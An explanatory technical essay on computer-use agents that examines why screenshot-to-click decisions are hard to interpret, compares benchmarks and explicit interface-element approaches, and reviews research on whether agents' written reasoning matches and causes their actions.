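# Direct screen-to-action decisions in computer-use agents: why they are hard to interpret, and whether explicit interface elements make them more transparent

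## What happens between the screenshot and the click?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface by clicking, scrolling and typing. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as to rename a file or find a flight, and the agent works towards that goal one screen at a time. It relies on a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, including the agent's actions. To click, the model outputs a screen position as a few characters of text, and ordinary software then moves the mouse there.

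Many agents go directly from screenshot to action. They return a position such as (512, 742) and leave no record of which buttons, fields or labels they recognised. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What's Missing in Screen-to-Action?*, call this design "screen-to-action" and object that it is a black box. They propose an explicit element step, in which the agent locates and describes the relevant objects on the screen before it chooses an action. This could make an agent easier to inspect, depending on what happens inside a single agent step and what "easier to inspect" means.

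### One step of an agent

A computer-use agent consists of a model and a harness, the program around the model. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do digital work, describes how the harness assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model proposes, and collects the results. This division matters for diagnosis because either part can cause a wrong click.

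A step begins when the harness captures the screen. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude processes the image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and each patch becomes one visual token, the image counterpart of a word or word fragment. A screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels needs 69 columns and 39 rows of patches, which makes 2,691 tokens. OpenAI's recent models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so the same screenshot at full size needs 2,040 patches. The patch boundaries don't depend on what is on the screen, so a long button spreads over several patches and two small icons may share one.

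The model next encodes the patches. Commercial developers publish little about this step, but open models usually use a vision encoder to turn each patch into a vector (a long list of numbers) that also carries information from other patches. Another layer then converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The input sequence also includes the instruction and the history of earlier screenshots, actions and remarks. The language model uses this sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. It generates both words and the digits of coordinates this way.

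The effect of input order on click accuracy suggests that looking and deciding overlap rather than happen in separate stages. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation recommends putting the instruction before the screenshot, because clicks are more accurate when the description of the target comes first. A plausible reason is that a model that processes its input from left to right can then use the instruction while processing the image.

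The harness now parses the text, converts the position to the coordinates of the real screen, performs the click and captures a new screenshot for the next step. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting another action. Converting the coordinates can go wrong. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide gives the example of a 1920×1080 image that Claude's standard-resolution models process at 1456×819. A developer who assumes 1568×882 instead will misplace every click. If the model correctly chooses a position at x = 1,000, the click should land at about 1,319 on the real screen, but it lands at 1,224, nearly a hundred pixels to the left, and the agent presses the wrong thing.

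### Elements, planning and grounding

A UI element is an object on the screen that a user can read or operate, such as a button, a text field, an icon or a menu item. Screens hold many of them, with an average of about 60 per sample in the benchmark that Li and colleagues assembled.

To use these elements, an agent has to plan and to ground. Planning means choosing what to do next, such as opening the File menu to save a document under a new name. Grounding means finding the place on the screen that an instruction or intention refers to, here the small area around the word "File". A screen-to-action model does both in one output. If it opens the Edit menu, we cannot tell from the coordinate alone whether it planned to open Edit or aimed at File and missed.

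Software often holds a description of what is on the screen. A browser represents the whole web page as a document object model, or DOM. From the DOM it derives the accessibility tree, a structured list of elements that screen readers and other assistive tools use. Cloudflare (2026) lists the contents of such a tree as roles, names, states, values and hierarchy. In the *Snapshots* page for Playwright, a browser automation tool, one line describes a checkbox with the name "Toggle Todo" and the reference e10. An agent that receives this line can request a click on e10 without giving any coordinates. Set-of-Mark also lets a model identify an element by a label, but it uses the screenshot. A program draws numbered marks on the elements in the image, and the model answers with a number.

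### Two ways to write the decision

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Leaving the history aside, as Li and colleagues do in their notation, the screen-to-action policy is

P(action | instruction, screen)

which reads "the probability of an action, given the instruction and the current screen". Training adjusts the model until the correct actions get high probability. An explicit element step splits the decision into two factors:

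P(elements | instruction, screen) × P(action | instruction, elements)

The first factor covers finding and describing the relevant elements, and the second covers choosing an action from that description.

The screen is missing from the second factor, and this is a bigger assumption than it looks. The rules of probability allow anyone to split the direct policy of an agent that writes a list first, but the split looks like this:

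P(action | instruction, screen) = Σ P(elements | instruction, screen) × P(action | instruction, screen, elements)

The sum runs over every list of elements that the model might write, and the screen stays in the last term. Removing it means assuming that, once the list is fixed, nothing else in the screenshot influences the action. An engineer can enforce this assumption with a bottleneck, an intermediate layer through which all information used for the decision must pass. For example, the engineer can give the list to a second model and withhold the image. UI-in-the-Loop, the agent that Li and colleagues trained, writes its elements, reasoning and action in a single response to the screenshot. The image therefore remains available throughout, and the shorter formula describes only how the agent is intended to work.

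Having the agent list interface elements before it clicks is still attractive because the list helps sort failures. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent lists the right element on 80 screens out of 100 and clicks correctly on 95% of those. On the other 20 screens the list is wrong, and the agent clicks correctly by luck 10% of the time. It therefore clicks correctly on 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 78% of screens. Of its 22 failures, 18 follow a wrong list and 4 follow a right one. A screen-to-action agent with the same score would also have 22 failures, but no list to sort them by. These counts identify causes only if the agent actually used the list when it chose the click.

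### What the standard tests measure

The most common score is click accuracy, the share of predicted clicks that fall inside the correct element's box. OpenAI's sample code for computer use applies the same check as a safeguard, permitting a click on a parcel-pickup page only if it falls inside the box of one approved control. Click accuracy matters in practice because, as Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* notes for the Claude 4.6 and 4.7 models, missed clicks leave forms empty and cause every later step to fail. But it is weak evidence of why a model clicked where it did, since a lucky guess inside the box scores the same as a correct identification.

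Four benchmarks recur in this field:

- ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of the earlier ScreenSpot, measures click accuracy for short instructions on phone, desktop and web screenshots.
- ScreenSpot-Pro measures click accuracy on high-resolution screens of professional software, such as design and programming tools, where targets are often tiny.
- AndroidControl measures whether a model predicts the right next action in recorded phone tasks; in its "High" setting the model receives only the overall goal.
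- OSWorld measures whether an agent completes whole tasks on a working desktop.

OSWorld is the closest of the four benchmarks to actual use. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes each task as an initial desktop state, an instruction and a verifier that scores the run. It cites scores from 78.7% to 86.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version, for Qwen3.8-Max, Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all above the human reference of 72.4%. All four benchmarks score where a click lands, which action the model picks, or how the task turns out, so an agent could get full marks on every one without explaining its actions or naming any interface element.

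### What the leading agents receive and return

The developers' documentation from late 2026 shows that the direct design is still in wide use. Through Anthropic's computer use tool, Claude receives screenshots and can call 17 functions, including left-clicking at a position given in screenshot pixels, typing, scrolling, and zooming to get part of the screen at full resolution. One sample response from Anthropic begins with a sentence saying that Claude will open the web browser, followed by a click at (512, 742). The sentence gives the click's purpose but does not identify the icon at that position. Another sample has no explanatory sentence, only a batch of actions: clicking at (640, 60), typing "pictures of cats", and requesting a new screenshot. In such batches, Claude can base several actions on a single screenshot.

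OpenAI's computer tool works in much the same way. The model receives a screenshot and returns a list of actions, such as a left click at x = 405, y = 157 followed by typing "penguin". For GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI recommends code execution, in which the model writes a short program to operate the interface and the harness runs it. How much a reader can learn from the program depends on how the model writes it. A mouse-control script may contain bare coordinates, while a browser script may refer to a button by its label.

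Gemini also takes a screenshot and a prompt. According to Google's *Computer use* guide, the model returns positions on a grid from 0 to 1000 in each direction, and the harness scales them to the real screen. The sample click at (450, 120) lands at (648, 108) on a 1440 by 900 pixel display. Gemini 4 and the Gemini 3 models add a field called "intent", a short text stating the action's purpose. In the sample it reads "Click the search box to type the destination." All three developers' models can also produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text written before the answer or action.

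Some commercial tools already give agents explicit elements for web pages. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, Claude can receive the accessibility tree and click on an element by its reference, and OpenAI's browser toolset supplies elements by role and label. Anthropic's tool falls back on coordinates for content the tree leaves out, such as remote desktops and graphics that a page draws itself. Anthropic's tool for the whole desktop uses only screenshots and coordinates.

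### Four meanings of "transparent"

Google's sample click includes a sentence about the search box, which makes it look more transparent than a pair of coordinates alone. People who call it more transparent may mean quite different things by the word.

They may mean that the record is readable. A person can understand the sentence about the search box but can make little of (450, 120). Readability depends only on the text, so a reader can judge it without opening the screenshot.

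A stricter requirement is that the record match the screen. The search box must exist, be at the recorded position, and accept a destination. Anyone with the screenshot can check this, and a program often can too if there is an accessibility tree.

Neither check establishes that the record gives the actual cause of the click, a property researchers call faithfulness. The model may have clicked near the top of the page because travel sites usually have a search box there, and then generated a sentence that fitted the click. That sentence would be readable and true but still give the wrong reason. If Gemini generates the fields in the order of Google's sample, with the coordinates first, the sentence comes too late to influence the click, although it may still describe something that did. To test for causes, a researcher has to change the element or its description, keep everything else fixed,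 and see whether the click moves.

Finally, a record may help someone find errors. Testing this means measuring whether the people or tools that use the record catch more wrong steps with it than without it, how long they take, and how many correct steps they flag by mistake. More detail does not guarantee a better result. Aggarwal and colleagues measured an average of 32.5 steps per task for one Gemini model at medium reasoning effort. If each screen had 60 elements, a complete listing would have almost 2,000 entries per task, and few reviewers would read them all.

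These properties can occur separately. Suppose an agent lists a Delete button as "Save" and clicks it for that reason. The entry does not match the screen, but it shows anyone investigating the error why the agent clicked. If the false label played no part in the click, the same entry would mislead them about the cause. Writing out elements might also improve the agent's accuracy while the list remains a poor guide to why it clicks, or reduce its accuracy somewhat while still giving a reviewer enough information to stop a wrong click in time.

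## Why does a click say so little about what the agent saw?

To click the right button, an agent has to read labels, recognise icons, work out which element the instruction means, and find its position. Li and colleagues' black-box objection has force because errors at different stages can lead to the same coordinate, so nobody can reliably infer the error from the coordinate.

### Four explanations for one click

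Suppose a toolbar has a "Save" button from x = 100 to x = 160 and a "Save As" button from x = 170 to x = 250, with a thin vertical line in the gap between them. A user tells the agent to click the button to the right of Save, and the agent clicks at x = 165. At least four errors fit this click:

- The model misreads text. It takes the dividing line for a capital I, the usual label of an Italic button, and clicks on it.
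- The model misunderstands the relation. It takes "to the right of Save" to mean the spot just past Save's right-hand edge.
- The model localises poorly. It correctly picks "Save As" but puts the click 45 pixels left of the button's centre, five pixels short of its edge.
- The harness fails to scale the coordinates. The model receives a 1920-pixel-wide screen shrunk to 1456 pixels and correctly picks x = 165 in the smaller image. That point is x = 218 on the real screen, well inside "Save As", but the harness clicks at 165.

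The remedies have little in common. A missing conversion is a bug in ordinary code, and retraining the model would not fix it. Bayes' rule shows how much the click helps a developer choose between two causes, A and B:

P(A | click) / P(B | click) = [P(click | A) / P(click | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last ratio is the odds before anyone looks at the click. The click changes those odds only if one error is more likely than the other to put it at 165. Otherwise, the developer learns nothing from it about which error occurred.

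Scaling errors can be mistaken for poor vision. In *PointerBench*, Sacco, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested precise pointing on 1,500 pairs of screenshots and instructions, and told the models to answer in pixels on a 1024 by 768 image. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max mostly answered on a grid from 0 to 1000 instead, and scored 3.1% and 2.8%. Converting their answers to pixels raised the scores to 78.1% and 55.4%.

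Some names for errors assume that the cause is known. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, a 2026 study of agent failures, separates grounding errors from planning mistakes, perception mistakes, and failures to think of operations hidden in menus. It counts an error as a grounding error only when the model intends the correct visible target and misses it. The click at x = 165 is therefore a grounding error only if the model meant "Save As".

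A click's position can leave it unclear whether the click was even wrong. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) carried out the clicks of three models on two working web applications and compared each result with that of clicking the intended target. About one in five clicks outside the target's box on a code-hosting site, and one in three in an online shop, did what the instruction asked. Of these successful clicks, many had landed on a duplicate, such as a second link to the same page. Some elements also responded to clicks slightly outside their boxes. If "Save As" did so, the click at x = 165 could have worked.

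### Correct clicks for the wrong reason

A click at x = 210, the middle of "Save As", counts as correct. The agent may have understood "to the right of", but it may also tend to click long labels, or have learned from other programs that the correct button is usually near that position. A single correct click is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, found signs that models rely on remembered positions. They took 390 steps from recorded web tasks and re-rendered the pages with controlled changes, such as a browser zoom of 70%. The zoom lowered the click accuracy of three models, each with about seven billion parameters, by between 3 and 8 percentage points. The drop alone is weak evidence of memorised positions, because a 70% zoom also shrinks each target to about half its area. But some clicks landed on whatever was now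 at the target's old position, which smaller targets would not explain. At the original zoom, relying on remembered positions in this way would have produced correct clicks.

Average scores can also hide unstable behaviour. When Wang and colleagues restyled the pages and shuffled their buttons, 698 of 4,680 predictions changed between right and wrong. Average accuracy barely changed because 378 predictions became wrong and 320 became right.

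Whether a model clicks the right element also depends on how the element is described. *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?* (Jandial, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 100 desktop elements, each with about 17 valid descriptions that GPT-4.1 generated and filtered and the researchers then reviewed by hand. One description might name the Pictures icon, and another might place it between its neighbours. OpenAI's Operator clicked outside the element on 13.5% of the descriptions, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model, on 20.6%. Misspellings, synonyms and paraphrases caused far fewer misses, at 3.0% for Operator and 2.5% for UI-TARS, although the researchers applied these only to the clearest descriptions. So a model that finds an element from one description may well miss it when another description relies on a different cue.

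### Changing the relation

Pairs of instructions can expose lucky clicks. *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) contains 994 test items in 497 pairs. Both items in a pair use the same screenshot and reference element, but the relation changes, for example from "left of" to "right of", which changes the correct target. A model that clicks the same element for both items can get only one right. The control is imperfect because other words, such as the verb, also change in 253 of the pairs.

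Nineteen models answered with coordinates. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 31.3% on the full set and 32.4% on 185 items that annotators had checked. The annotators picked the right element 96.9% of the time, but they only had to choose between two boxes, while the models had to find the right place on the whole screen.

Pairing the instructions revealed that some correct clicks were lucky. In one pair, the first instruction was to click the element above a "replace" control, and the second was to click the element below it. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 clicked almost the same place both times, so they got "below" right by accident. Fifteen of the nineteen models also scored higher on "left of" than on "right of", which suggests that some of their correct answers came from a habit of clicking towards the left.

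To study the failures, Jahin and Parvez sorted all 18,886 answers by whether the click hit the target, the distractor (the element that the paired instruction asks for), or neither. If models mainly confused left with right, many clicks should have hit the distractor.

| Relation | Target | Distractor | Neither | Target's share of clicks on either candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 14.8% | 1.6% | 83.2% | 90% of 443 |
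| Above or below | 16.1% | 1.7% | 79.2% | 90% of 481 |
| Nearest or farthest | 6.1% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 89% of 184 |
| Position in a list | 31.1% | 6.8% | 60.3% | 82% of 1,022 |
| Same row or same column | 4.7% | 1.7% | 92.5% | 73% of 173 |
| Fully visible or partly hidden | 6.1% | 4.9% | 88.1% | 55% of 298 |
| Inside or outside | 3.2% | 2.6% | 91.9% | 55% of 157 |

Unreadable answers make up the rest of each row. Between 60% and 92% of answers hit neither candidate. Clicks that did hit a candidate usually hit the right one, except for visibility and containment, where the choice was no better than chance. The figure for rows and columns is unreliable, since it falls to 53% under a looser rule for counting hits. On the checked items, Opus 4.7 hit a candidate 62 times, and 60 of those hits were correct. Jahin and Parvez conclude that most failures come from failing to locate the candidates rather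 than from misunderstanding the relation.

That conclusion is stronger than the sorting supports. The click at x = 165 would count as "neither" whichever of the four errors caused it, and one of those errors is a misunderstood relation. The paper's error analysis suggests that such misunderstandings occur. In 28% of Opus 4.7's failures, the click landed on or near the reference element, as it would if an agent ignored "to the right of" and clicked Save. In 25% of its failures on pairs, both instructions produced nearly the same click. Jahin and Parvez describe these as failures to combine the relation with elements that the model had already detected, which fits poorly with their main conclusion, although the clicks are compatible with both readings.

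A scaling error also affected the first results. OpenAI's service shrank large screenshots without notice, and GPT-5 gave click positions for the smaller image. This pulled its clicks closer together, and it appeared to have ignored the relation in 41% of its failures on pairs. After the correction, the figure was 24%.

A click's distance from the target doesn't show why it missed, either. Jahin and Parvez also counted clicks within twice the target's diagonal of its centre. On computer-generated screenshots, 62% to 76% of clicks passed this looser test in the seven models they list, and they attributed most of the errors there to slight imprecision. But a click on the wrong button can also pass. If "Save As" is 30 pixels high, its diagonal is about 85 pixels, and the permitted circle extends 171 pixels from its centre, far enough to cover the whole Save button. On real desktop screenshots,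 at most 23% of clicks passed.

### What marking the candidates revealed

Jahin and Parvez next tested four models with Set-of-Mark, numbering only the target and the distractor. GPT-5 rose from 30% to 87%, OS-Atlas-Base-7B from 10% to 52%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 22% to 57%. Opus 4.7 rose from 31% to 40%, which could be due to chance.

With the marks, the model doesn't have to find the candidates among everything else on the screen or write precise coordinates. If those two tasks caused many of the failures, the marks should lead to large gains.

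But the marks also narrow the model's choice from anywhere on the screen to two options, so guessing alone scores 50%. OS-Atlas scored only 52%, so its 42-point gain is no evidence that it understands spatial relations. GPT-5's 87% is much better evidence of that understanding. Opus 4.7 scored below 50%, perhaps because some of its replies named neither mark. The method works as a diagnostic, but a program that marks elements on a real screen can't identify in advance the two that matter. Marks can also lower accuracy. Qwen's accuracy on list positions fell 32 points from 81%.

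Two attempts to help without marks, both tested only on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, made no clear difference. A chain-of-thought prompt that named the relation added 0.5 points. The model named the relation correctly in its reasoning but still gave the wrong coordinate. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs, added 1.5 points. The vector was the average difference between activations on items the model had got right and those it had got wrong. Both gains were within chance.

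Jahin and Parvez take these results as a sign that the problem is in perception, or in linking words to what is on the screen. This is plausible, but one prompt and one steering method on a single small model are weak evidence. A poorly chosen steering vector would also have had no effect.

### How far newer models have moved on

The benchmark's figures warrant some caution. Of the 994 items, 704 use computer-generated screenshots, including every item on containment and visibility. The containment items also reuse just four reference elements. The commercial models date from May 2026 or earlier.

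Newer models do far better on at least one kind of relation. Sacco and colleagues' tests include 60 spreadsheet items that describe a target by its position relative to something else. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 got 98.3% of these right, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 96.7%. A spreadsheet has a regular grid with labelled rows and columns, so these results don't show that the models can handle crowded toolbars or overlapping windows. In professional programs, Fable 5 hit 92.9% of text targets but only 71.1% of icons.

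Some smaller models still struggle when an instruction locates the target relative to something else. UI-Venus-2-9B, which specialises in grounding, scored between 89% and 100% on spreadsheet cells and headers, but 3% on the 33 items that gave an offset from another position. Both sets of items used the same kind of grid, so poor aim alone cannot explain such a large gap.

Sacco and colleagues also show that asking for a box instead of a point, as they did for some text targets, can reveal more about an error. Fable 5 drew too large a box on 26.1% of these items, while GPT-5.6 Sol's most common error was cutting off part of the text, which it did on 39.6%. With a single point, these two errors could look identical.

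### Diagnosing an agent from outside

A black box can still be diagnosed by changing what goes in and watching what comes out. In the Save example, a developer can edit the screenshot or the instruction and ask the model again, without carrying out any clicks. If one error is at work and it recurs consistently, the four explanations predict different positions:

| Change | Line read as "I" | Relation misunderstood | Poor localisation | Missing conversion |
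|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the toolbar 600 pixels to the right | 765 | 765 | about 765 | 620 |
| Erase the dividing line | no longer 165 | 165 | about 165 | 165 |
| Say "click Save As" instead | inside "Save As" | inside "Save As" | about 165 | 165 |

No two columns match, so these three changes distinguish the four errors. The missing conversion stands out in the first row because it shrinks every distance, including the 600 pixels.

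Wang and colleagues tested many screens, keeping the screenshot and target fixed but replacing the target's name with a description such as "the button above" another element. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 65.8% for GTA1-7B, from 86.9% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 91.0% to 35.0% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The target's size did not change, so it cannot explain these drops. Part of the cause may be that the new instruction names a second element, which the models could click instead. The test was also limited to web pages and to three models that share an ancestor.

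*GlassGround* (2026) lists two similar benchmarks, ScreenHaystack and WinDeskGround, which vary the target's position and how windows overlap. Researchers can also vary the output. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026), changing only the answer format of one model, from coordinates to text labels, raised the rate at which it followed structured interface data from 0.11 to 0.98.

Part of the search for failures can be automated. Jandial and colleagues had GPT-4.1 study instructions that a model had followed correctly, write harder ones for the same element, and try again for up to ten rounds. Up to 84% of the failure-causing instructions it selected described the element accurately, so those failures were the tested model's errors. The trial covered 50 screenshots and two models.

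These methods work well only when each change isolates one thing. When Jahin and Parvez blurred the screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 22.0% to 16.7%, compared with 6.5% on a blank image. Blurring makes text illegible, but it also softens icons and button edges, so any of these could have caused the drop. Jahin and Parvez suggest covering only the text or replacing it with random letters, but they have not run those tests.

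Most such experiments also reveal a model's general tendencies, while a developer investigating an incident wants to know what caused one click. Finding out requires a saved screenshot, access to the same version of the model, and a list of possible causes that includes the real one. If the agent had written "Italic button at x = 165" before clicking, the developer could have found the misread line immediately, provided the agent clicked there for that reason.

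## Does the agent's written reasoning explain its click?

Many agents write out a plan or reasoning before they act. In its standard prompt, UI-TARS is told to write a small plan that ends with one sentence giving the next action and its target element. GUI-Owl, another open agent, writes its reasoning before the action and a short conclusion after it. This chain of thought could explain the click if it matches the click and also influenced it. Researchers have mostly measured whether it matches.

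### Scoring the text and the action separately

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, examined phone agents that write a chain of thought before each action. Benchmarks usually compare the agent's action with a reference action from a recorded task. Dong and colleagues kept that comparison and added one for the text:

- Exact Match (EM) is 1 if the agent's action equals the reference action, including details such as the click position or typed text, and 0 otherwise.
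- Ground-Truth Alignment (GTA) is 1 if the action that the text implies equals the reference action, and 0 otherwise.

If a is the agent's action, a* the reference action, c the chain of thought and f(c) the action it implies, then for each step

EM = 1 if a = a*, otherwise 0

GTA = 1 if f(c) = a*, otherwise 0

For clicks, "equal" means close enough to count as a hit. The reported scores are averages over all steps. Crossing the two gives four outcomes, shown here with the results of GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI, a dataset of tasks in Chinese apps:

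| | Action matches the reference | Action does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Text implies the reference action | Ideal: 58% | Execution gap: 22% |
| Text implies another action | Reasoning gap: 3% | Both wrong: 17% |

The ideal steps count towards both scores, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other:

GTA − EM = execution gap − reasoning gap

Here the difference is 19 points (80 − 61, or equivalently 22 − 3). GUI-Owl-7B chose a wrong action on 39% of steps, and on more than half of those its text implied the right one. If the measurement is sound, a developer should look first at how the model turns its plan into an action.

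### An example of each gap

Dong and colleagues illustrate the reasoning gap with a request to play news podcasts in the New York Times app. UI-TARS-1.5-7B wrote that it was in the health section and would click the back button in the top left corner. It then pressed the phone's own back key. EM is 1 because this was the reference action, and GTA is 0 because the text referred to a different control. Both controls probably return to an earlier page, so the text would hardly have misled anyone about the agent's purpose.

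Wang and colleagues give an example that fits the definition of an execution gap. The instruction was to click "Notifications" on a settings page. The model's text correctly placed that option in the left sidebar, below "Privacy and data" and above "Security and logins", but its coordinates pointed somewhere else. Anyone reading only the text would have approved the step. A developer who compares the text with the click can see that the model identified the right target but gave the wrong coordinates. Jahin and Parvez saw a similar mismatch in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

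### Results for six models

Dong and colleagues tested six models from three families. AgentCPM-GUI receives only the current screenshot, UI-TARS also receives up to four earlier steps, and GUI-Owl receives a text summary of what it has done. The datasets were AITZ (4,724 steps), CAGUI (4,516) and the "High" setting of AndroidControl (10,161). Each cell below gives the execution gap and then the reasoning gap, as percentages of all steps:

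| Model | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5 / 9.4 | 2.3 / 8.1 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.7 / 9.4 | 9.1 / 2.6 | 9.2 / 2.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.5 / 10.6 | 10.4 / 2.4 | 9.2 / 2.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 2.1 | 5.5 / 5.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3 / 5.1 | 21.8 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 4.7 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2 / 5.8 | 18.3 / 2.6 | 10.4 / 6.2 |

GTA was higher than EM in 14 of the 18 model-dataset pairs, so the execution gap was larger than the reasoning gap in those pairs. Dong and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning correct reasoning into an executable action. The reasoning gap was larger in the other four pairs. Dong and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that the models learned by imitating recorded actions, which let a model act correctly even when its written reasoning implies a different action.

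They also compared UI-TARS models with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on AndroidControl. They report that both gaps shrank as the models grew, but that execution gaps stayed above 10% even at 72 billion. Large models may well still have execution gaps, but the 10% figure is doubtful. The table shows gaps of about 9% for the two 7-billion-parameter versions on that dataset, so the 72-billion-parameter model's gap should be below 9% if gaps shrink with size.

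### Can the evaluator be trusted?

Someone has to decide which action a piece of free text implies. Dong and colleagues gave this job to AgentCPM-GUI-8B, which is also one of the six models they tested. The implied action f(c) is the one this evaluator considers most probable:

f(c) = the action a with the highest P(a | text, history, screen)

The evaluator needs the screenshot because a phrase like "the confirm button below" doesn't give a position by itself.

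To check the evaluator, Dong and colleagues drew 1,800 cases, 200 from each dataset for one model of each family. Two people judged every case separately. The researchers dropped cases where the two disagreed or either found the case undecidable, leaving 1,431. The evaluator agreed with the human verdict on 77% to 94% of these, depending on the model and dataset. The dropped cases were probably harder, so the evaluator's accuracy on ordinary steps may be lower.

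These errors matter because they can be about as large as the gaps being measured. For GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI, the evaluator was wrong on 21% of the checked cases, and the execution gap is 22%. There is reason to expect the errors to inflate the execution gap rather than largely cancel out, because an evaluator that sees the screen can find the right button even when the text is vague. AgentCPM-GUI-8B itself chooses the reference action on 91% of CAGUI steps, and four of the other five models have their largest execution gap on that dataset. A useful control would be to give the evaluator the same screenshots with uninformative text and count how often it still finds the reference action.

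The opposite error can also happen, because the evaluator has to produce a position for each click, and if it misses, good written reasoning counts as wrong. The benchmark also accepts only one action per step, so reasonable alternatives can count as wrong. In Dong and colleagues' example of "both wrong", the agent decides to close a discount pop-up before looking for a table lamp, as many people would.

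### Agreement between text and action is not causation

Even a perfect evaluator would measure only whether the text and the action agree. Suppose a model recognises the Save button, and this recognition separately produces the sentence "I will click Save" and the click. The two would always agree, but deleting the sentence would not change the click. This is possible because the model still has the screenshot when it writes its action, as does an agent that lists elements first. The model can take the position from the image and ignore what it has written.

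Training an agent's reasoning to agree with its actions doesn't show that the reasoning explains them. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) describes a reward for consistency between an agent's thought and its action. Rules check the text for cues, such as an intention to type, tap or scroll, and assign a score s from −1 (contradiction) to 1 (agreement). The reward is (s + 1) / 2, so a clear contradiction earns 0 and full agreement earns 1. Training can raise this reward by making the action follow the text or by making the text describe an action the model would have taken anyway. The paper calls the result faithful, but the score doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

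Testing whether written reasoning causes an agent's actions requires changing the reasoning while keeping everything else fixed. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*. They sampled the actions of three open models 512 times on each of 3,438 recorded steps. When a model wrote fresh reasoning in every run, its actions varied more than when it answered directly. When the researchers fixed one piece of reasoning and sampled only the action, most steps had one dominant action. The runs shared the same screenshot and instruction, so fresh reasoning is the main thing that could have made the actions vary more. This is good evidence that the reasoning influences these agents' actions.

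An agent's written reasoning can influence its click in ways that have little to do with the reason it gives, so evidence that the text influences the click is weaker evidence that it explains the click. Wang and colleagues describe a failure in which the model was told to click a Verizon image. It wrote that the image was "located at the bottom" of the product details, then clicked an unrelated image at the bottom of the screen. Wang and colleagues believe that this phrase misled the model. Deleting the phrase and running the model again would test this. If the model then clicked the right image, the text would have revealed the cause of the error, but only to a reader who suspected that phrase.

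### Disagreement as a warning

A mismatch between text and action can help catch errors, whether or not the text caused the action. Qu and colleagues had three larger models judge 10,000 steps by GUI-Owl-7B. Each judge inferred 32 times which action the reasoning implied, and a majority vote decided whether that was the action GUI-Owl had taken. The action matched the reference 73.7% of the time when it agreed with the reasoning and 18.3% of the time when it did not.

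Checking for mismatches between the agent's text and its action would miss nearly half of its errors. GUI-Owl-7B chose 4,013 wrong actions, and the judges found a mismatch on 2,037 of them. On the rest, the text and action agreed, so a person comparing the two would have noticed nothing. The judges found 2,493 mismatches in total, so the action was wrong in about four out of five. Some of these mismatches were the judges' own mistakes, since their verdict was correct on only 89.8% of 648 test cases that the researchers had selected by hand.

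Qu and colleagues also sorted 108 of the mismatches by type. In 66, the agent performed a different kind of action from the one in its text, and in 40 it performed the right kind on the wrong target. Most mismatches in this sample therefore don't fit the view that the agent knows what to do but clicks in the wrong place.

### When reasoning improves the click and when it harms it

Written reasoning often makes agents less accurate at plain pointing, so it isn't an easy route to transparency. In *GUI-G²*, Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a seven-billion-parameter model with the same main reward, one that reasons before pointing and one that points directly. On ScreenSpot-v2, the direct version scored 93.3% with an average of 16 tokens, and the reasoning version scored 88.7% with 130. Tang and colleagues suggest that the reasoning tokens compete with the image for the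 model's attention, which would explain the drop, but the comparison doesn't test this.

The length of the reasoning may matter as well. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled responses of varying length on ScreenSpot-v2 and grouped them into bins of 30 tokens. Accuracy fell as responses got longer, especially beyond 250 tokens. They also trained one small model on the same recorded steps with and without the reasoning text. Compared with the model's starting point, accuracy dropped substantially with the text and only a little without it. This makes training on long reasoning a likely cause of the decline, rather than difficult screens leading to longer answers.

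Part of the problem may lie in how training weighs the tokens. The dataset that Yang and colleagues built has an average of 210 tokens of reasoning per step. Suppose that the description of the action takes another 40 tokens and the coordinates take 10. If every token counts equally, the coordinates contribute 10 / 260, or about 4%, of what the model is trained to get right. Yang and colleagues therefore give the action and the coordinates their own weights:

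loss = −[log P(reasoning) + α × log P(action) + β × log P(coordinates)] / (R + α × A + β × G)

Here R, A and G are the numbers of reasoning, action and coordinate tokens, and each probability is conditional on everything before it. With α = 1 and β = 10, the coordinates' share in the example rises to 100 / 350, or about 29%. Yang and colleagues also mix in examples without reasoning and report that the combination reduces the damage to grounding. The mixing may make the agent less transparent, because a model that has learned to find the button without reasoning may depend less on its reasoning when it does write some.

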